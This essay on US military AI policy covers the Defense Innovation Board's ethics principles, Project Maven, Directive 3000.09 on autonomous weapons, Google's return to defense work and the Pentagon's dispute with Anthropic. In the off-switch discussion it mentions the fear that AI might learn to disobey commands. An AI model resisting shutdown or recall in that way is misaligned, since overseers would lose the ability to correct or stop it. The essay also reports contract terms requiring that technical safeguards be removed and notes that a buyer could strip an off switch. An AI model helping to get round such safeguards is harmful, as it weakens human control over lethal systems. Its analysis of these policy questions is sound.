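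Members disagreed about how far to take this. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) note that discussion at Georgetown University on 31 October "swirled around the 'off switch question'". The supporting document explains that the military already uses some non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain it. But the board also thought it "not unreasonable" to fear that AI might learn to disobey commands. The compromise wording passed with all in favor.

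Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, announced on 24 February 2020 that it had adopted the principles. The wording had changed a little. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for AI Development, Use* quotes a requirement for "judgement and care", and a promise to "minimize" unintended bias where the board had written "avoid". "Minimize" is easier to satisfy but also more realistic, since the board had noted that every system has some bias. The JAIC would coordinate putting the principles into practice, according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*.

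### Recruitment, restraint and speed

The principles may well have been partly a recruitment campaign. Ignatius reported that the Pentagon aimed its outreach at engineers who disliked the idea of working with the military. The board named public trust and closer work with industry among its reasons for writing the principles, and said that it had not designed them to "restrict the Department's capabilities". The Next Web complained in *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that the text contains little detail about the battlefield.

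Rules that restrain the military can also help it recruit, though, because a skeptical engineer has little reason to be impressed by rules that never stop anything. The board's supporting document does set such a limit, saying that if the full deployment of a system may lead to unintended harm, the department "should not use that system". Enforcement was weaker. The board described the principles as a goal and wanted the JAIC to assess whether projects followed them. But the JAIC existed to speed up adoption, so it would often have been reviewing projects it was also promoting.

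An unnamed senior official defended the process to Ignatius, saying, "We’ve created ways for people who hate us to express their views." The column does not link the remark to McCord, so it is not evidence of his opinion.

McCord wanted teams to ship early and improve a product in use, while the board wrote that ethics cannot be "bolted on" after a product is built. The board tried to reconcile speed and care by recommending that the JAIC sort uses of AI by risk, an approach that works well for software that maps wildfires. The department could then move quickly on mature, low-risk tools and more cautiously on the rest.

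McCord's method works less well where lives depend on frequent updates. Retraining a model on new data in effect creates a new model, so earlier test results may no longer hold. The board warned that without automatic checks on the data and the model, errors could build up across the department's systems. The method can therefore be compatible with careful review only if testing becomes about as fast as development.

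### Purchasing, standards and persuasion

By August 2019 McCord was free to offer his own proposals, and he talked more about markets than about rules. He wanted to take "a page from the playbook of clean energy" by having the government buy AI with ethical and safe properties. Early government orders can give companies a market before private customers are willing to pay extra for such features. His examples were fair lending software, facial recognition with clear accountability, criminal justice tools whose reasoning people can follow, and safe aviation software. He didn't include weapons, although the method should work especially well in defense, where the government is often the only customer.

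He also wanted the United States to take a larger part in setting global standards, and to write some of its own that were "world-leading in ethics and safety". He thought this would take few resources but be easy to neglect. He said it would not get done if one person had the job, so he proposed properly staffed policy teams that could bring democratic countries together.

McCord's most ambitious idea was a free package of AI technology, modeled on Google's Android operating system. It would be useful and common enough that rival systems without "off switches or ethics libraries" would lose much of their appeal. It could include federated learning, which would let hospitals, for example, train a shared model on their own computers and send out only changes to the model, not patients' records. He saw the package as an answer to China's export of surveillance technology.

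The package might win over a government that buys Chinese systems because they are cheap and work well. It would appeal less to a government that wants to watch its opponents, which would see privacy protection as a defect. If the code were open, as much of Android's is, a buyer could also remove the off switch. McCord's idea seems better suited to setting a default for undecided countries than to changing the minds of determined autocrats.

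Smith asked whether having to fight a public relations battle over projects like Maven held back the United States. McCord agreed that there was a problem. He said that after a long struggle between business and government, the two had combined their talents with those of universities during the Cold War, and that all three now needed a new way to work together. He thought they could find it through inspiration, markets and government purchasing, "not based on compelling businesses to do so".

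He said only that "we probably took steps forward and took steps backward" on Maven itself, without specifying which steps he meant. Both are plausible, since the project had put working software into the field but the Pentagon had also lost Google's help over it. He partly blamed his own side, saying that people were ready for a call based on values and "we haven't done quite a good enough job in inspiring them". He suggested that building a worldwide disaster-response system with other countries would inspire them. Many of the employees who signed the Google letter might gladly have worked on such a system, but that would not have settled whether they should work on drone video.

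Appeals to American values also won't persuade everyone. Ignatius describes a Pentagon official who assured a leading AI engineer that the Constitution and the Bill of Rights would prevent abuses. The engineer replied that these meant little to him because he was not a US citizen. The best answer is that the board also based its principles on the law of war, which protects civilians of any nationality. That helps with concerns about bombing, but it is much less reassuring to a foreigner worried about peacetime surveillance.

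### Google's return to military work

After the 2018 protest, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). That July, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google's Gemini was already available on the Pentagon's general AI platform when Grok and ChatGPT joined it in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

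In April 2026 Google went further and agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. The surveillance limit applies only to domestic surveillance, so the foreign engineer's objection still stands.

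Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal by the time it became public, and about 1,000 had signed by early May, far fewer than in 2018. Google kept the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms, which made refusing look riskier. Anthropic did refuse, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. McCord had hoped that government purchasing would create demand for safeguards, but here the Pentagon used its power as a customer to loosen them.

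Some of Google's AI researchers have since left. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at its DeepMind laboratory, resigned after months of asking for stronger restrictions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. In October Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London who had joined to work on power grids, quit over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Her colleague Andreas Kirsch left the same month, saying that Google appeared to be unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. Google answered that it reviews all such contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews.

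## Human judgment and autonomous weapons

McCord did not say in any of his printed remarks whether the military should let a weapon choose its own targets. The subject does not come up in the long interview of August 2019. His closest remark, in the Eye on AI transcript, was about other people's weapons. He worried that AI might let a single person, an "AI version of an Osama bin Laden", do damage across the global economy.

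Two reports of his July 2018 presentation don't mention autonomous weapons. C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018) quotes him on ethics, safety and deterring war, and Ferdinando quotes him on the benefits of AI. Two recordings might contain more, but neither comes with a transcript. DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board Holds Public Meeting* (2018) is a video of the whole meeting, almost two and a half hours long. CNAS's *The Intersection of Commercial and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a podcast from 14 March 2018 in which McCord talked with Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so the subject could easily have come up.

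*The West Is Testing Out a Lot of Shiny New Military Tech* (Guyer, 2022), an article by a Vox journalist about military technology in Ukraine, quotes remarks McCord made in September 2022. The think tank's profile of him also lists the article as his own, but the byline is Guyer's. McCord called the conflict the first broadband war, because Starlink satellites let Ukrainian forces send high-quality video. He thought Ukraine was "half a generation ahead" at working new technology into its ways of fighting. Neither remark addresses who or what should pick the targets.

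### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, while McCord worked there. It issued the directive in 2012 and amended it in May 2017. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "after activation, can select and engage targets without human intervention", according to Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that later rewrote the directive. He gave the definition in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

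That covers some old weapons. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, has an automatic mode for when more missiles are coming in than its operator can handle. Horowitz said that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Radar-hunting missiles are similar. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which later turns on its own sensor, finds a radar and destroys it. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous, but nobody can intervene if the radar is on a hospital roof.

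The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target. On a ship in the open sea, the decision to switch the Phalanx to automatic may be enough human judgment, because almost anything flying at the ship very fast is a missile. Using automatic mode near a busy airport would need much closer supervision.

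Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department never clarified what "appropriate" means. The vagueness lets one rule cover ship guns, missiles and weapons nobody has built yet, but it also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

The directive also requires a military service that wants an autonomous weapon to test the weapon's hardware and software rigorously under realistic conditions. Under the 2012 rules, three senior officials then had to review the proposal. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a vendor's summary, names them as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition. A weapon that passes can go ahead, so the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review.

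The 2012 directive also did not cover cyber operations, mines or unarmed drones. Project Maven's detection software is not a weapon, so most of McCord's known work would have fallen outside the directive.

The 2018 AI strategy he helped write was broader. According to CNAS (2020), it stressed that people are essential to developing and using AI, and called for a "human-centered adoption of AI". That phrase is too general to settle any question about weapons, since the Pentagon could keep people at the center of its AI projects and still field a gun with an automatic mode.

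### McCord on seeing more and choosing better

The best evidence of McCord's own thinking is one sentence he said to the Defense Innovation Board in July 2018. He said AI gives people the opportunity to "see more deeply, to act with greater precision", to have "more choices and scenarios", and to get better advice. He added that it "changes the nature of things".

In every part of that sentence, a person sees, acts or chooses with help from AI. This is decision support, and it fits McCord's work on Maven and on planning software. He did not say that people should make every decision to kill. A commander who activates a weapon that finds its own target is also, in a sense, acting with greater precision, and someone who praises better advice in one speech may favor more automation elsewhere.

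Jack Shanahan was more explicit in Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (September 2019), where he called himself the department's strongest proponent of AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. The JAIC was working toward AI on conventional weapons, and Shanahan was wary of arms control. There is no good reason to attribute these views to McCord, who had left by then.

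### From drone video to a strike

A hypothetical example shows how much judgment it takes to turn good advice into a good decision. A drone films a village road, and software labels a vehicle "military truck, 80%". An analyst watches the clip, sees men loading long crates, and reports a probable weapons delivery. A commander, with a lawyer's advice, decides whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, then orders a strike. The pilot looks once more and can still hold fire if a child walks into the road.

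The software has not selected anything to attack. The analyst, the commander and the pilot have each used their judgment, as have the engineers who chose which objects the software would look for and the confidence level required for an alert. Still, all of these people could remain in the process while thinking much less.

If the software raises 20 alerts an hour, the analyst has three minutes for each. At 200, the analyst has 18 seconds, which is enough to confirm that there is a truck but probably not to work out what is in the crates. The commander faces similar time pressure. If the truck is about to reach a town, asking for another look may mean losing it.

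Too much trust in the software is harder to notice. An analyst who has seen 50 correct labels in a row may accept the next one even if it mislabels a farmer's truck. The analyst may also stop checking the parts of the image the software hasn't marked. If the software misses a bus behind the truck, the commander's estimate of civilian harm may leave out the passengers.

Maven's first users had the opposite problem. Lawfare, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Its detections were wrong more than half the time. Yet during a live US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, which is what McCord meant by seeing more deeply. People stay alert when software is usually wrong. The danger is probably greater later, when the software is right often enough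 that people stop checking it but still makes enough mistakes to get the wrong person killed.

By 2026 the volume was much greater. Maven helped to generate roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so each person may have had longer than that to decide, but careful checking would have taken a very large staff.

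The military had also combined Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the two suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. An analyst can check a box drawn on an image by looking at the image, but checking a model's summary of thousands of intelligence reports means going back to the reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark did not involve targeting, and a model given the right documents should do better, but the range is a good reason to test each use separately.

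### Who is responsible for a strike

In 2018 the Arms Control Association criticized Maven, warning that computer vision was moving the military toward weapons that could act on their own. Officials had said they would keep human judgment in lethal decisions, but they had not ruled out removing it in the future. More recently, some critics have shifted their attention to decision support. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military operation, not autonomy as such. In this view, software can affect who is killed by filtering which people and places a commander considers, even though a person approves every order.

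Horowitz replied that the law already deals with this. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, and they answer for the use of force whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. He said the law of war and the Pentagon's rules for applying it keep people involved in these decisions, while Directive 3000.09 governs how the department develops and fields weapons. He also pointed out that soldiers have strong reasons to reject unreliable weapons, since their lives depend on their equipment.

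This is a good answer to the claim that AI leaves nobody responsible, but a weaker one to the critics of decision support, because a commander can be fully responsible for a decision and still have had no time to make it well. Horowitz largely agrees. He told Schneider that he worries less about rogue drone swarms than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust it too much. Soldiers in the field have training and standard procedures to guard against this, but their superiors may not.

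Schneider asked what legal duties are worth if the people in charge ignore them. Horowitz said that this worry was a case against working with the Pentagon in any field, and that it had no special bearing on autonomous weapons. He is right, but a company deciding whether to sell AI to the Pentagon has to consider both concerns.

Scharre has raised a different worry about speed. Stock-trading programs have caused crashes in milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, and he asked 80,000 Hours listeners to consider whether a "flash war" could start the same way. A commander's legal responsibility would do little to stop such a war.

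### The directive since 2023

The department reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The revision made clearer which weapons need senior review before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) kept the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and expressly excluded systems that are not weapons, so it still does not cover decision support.

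One addition requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's AI ethical principles, according to the Department of Defense. McCord announced the request for those principles in 2018. He is not known to have asked for them to apply to weapons, but this requirement is the clearest link between his public work and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

The new AI strategy of January 2026 raised doubts about whether those rules would last. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the strategy "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The memo published by the Department of War mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09. But the claim goes too far, because the memo does not repeal the directive, and leaving a requirement out of a later memo does not cancel it. Horowitz still treated the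 directive as current policy in March 2026.

The memo makes the directive easier to bypass. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the memo. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive parts of it, though the memo doesn't specify a waiver for any weapon or rule.

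Two recent arguments support the opposite view. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* for "meaningful human control" of the department's AI, a phrase that would focus attention on whether a person has the time and information to decide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants faster adoption but would modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. It warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could endanger soldiers, make conflict more likely and discourage adoption. The last risk matters to anyone who wants the military to use more AI, as McCord did, because special operators have already unplugged one system they did not trust.

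### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and he soon signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed any lawful use, Human Rights Watch reported.

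In practice, the two positions differ in who can change the limits. Governments are still discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09 because it is the department's own policy. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore relies on the department to keep its rules, whereas one that sets its own red line keeps that limit even if the rules change.

Horowitz thought the fight was needless. He agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready to run autonomous weapons, but said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking for that. He also disliked the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it means. The phrase covers very little if it means that no person is involved at any stage, since somebody still has to activate the weapon, but under the Pentagon's definition it covers the Phalanx.

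One proposed compromise was to offer models only through the cloud. Autonomous weapons generally have to work without a data link, especially when an enemy is jamming signals, so a cloud-only model cannot control one. Horowitz found this distinction fairly persuasive with present technology. But a cloud model can still help plan operations and recommend targets. Claude had been doing that in the Iran war, where people decided whether to act on its suggestions, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented this use.

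Anthropic's refusal lost it business and did not change the Pentagon's terms. The Washington Examiner reported that the department later announced agreements with seven technology companies, which did not include Anthropic.
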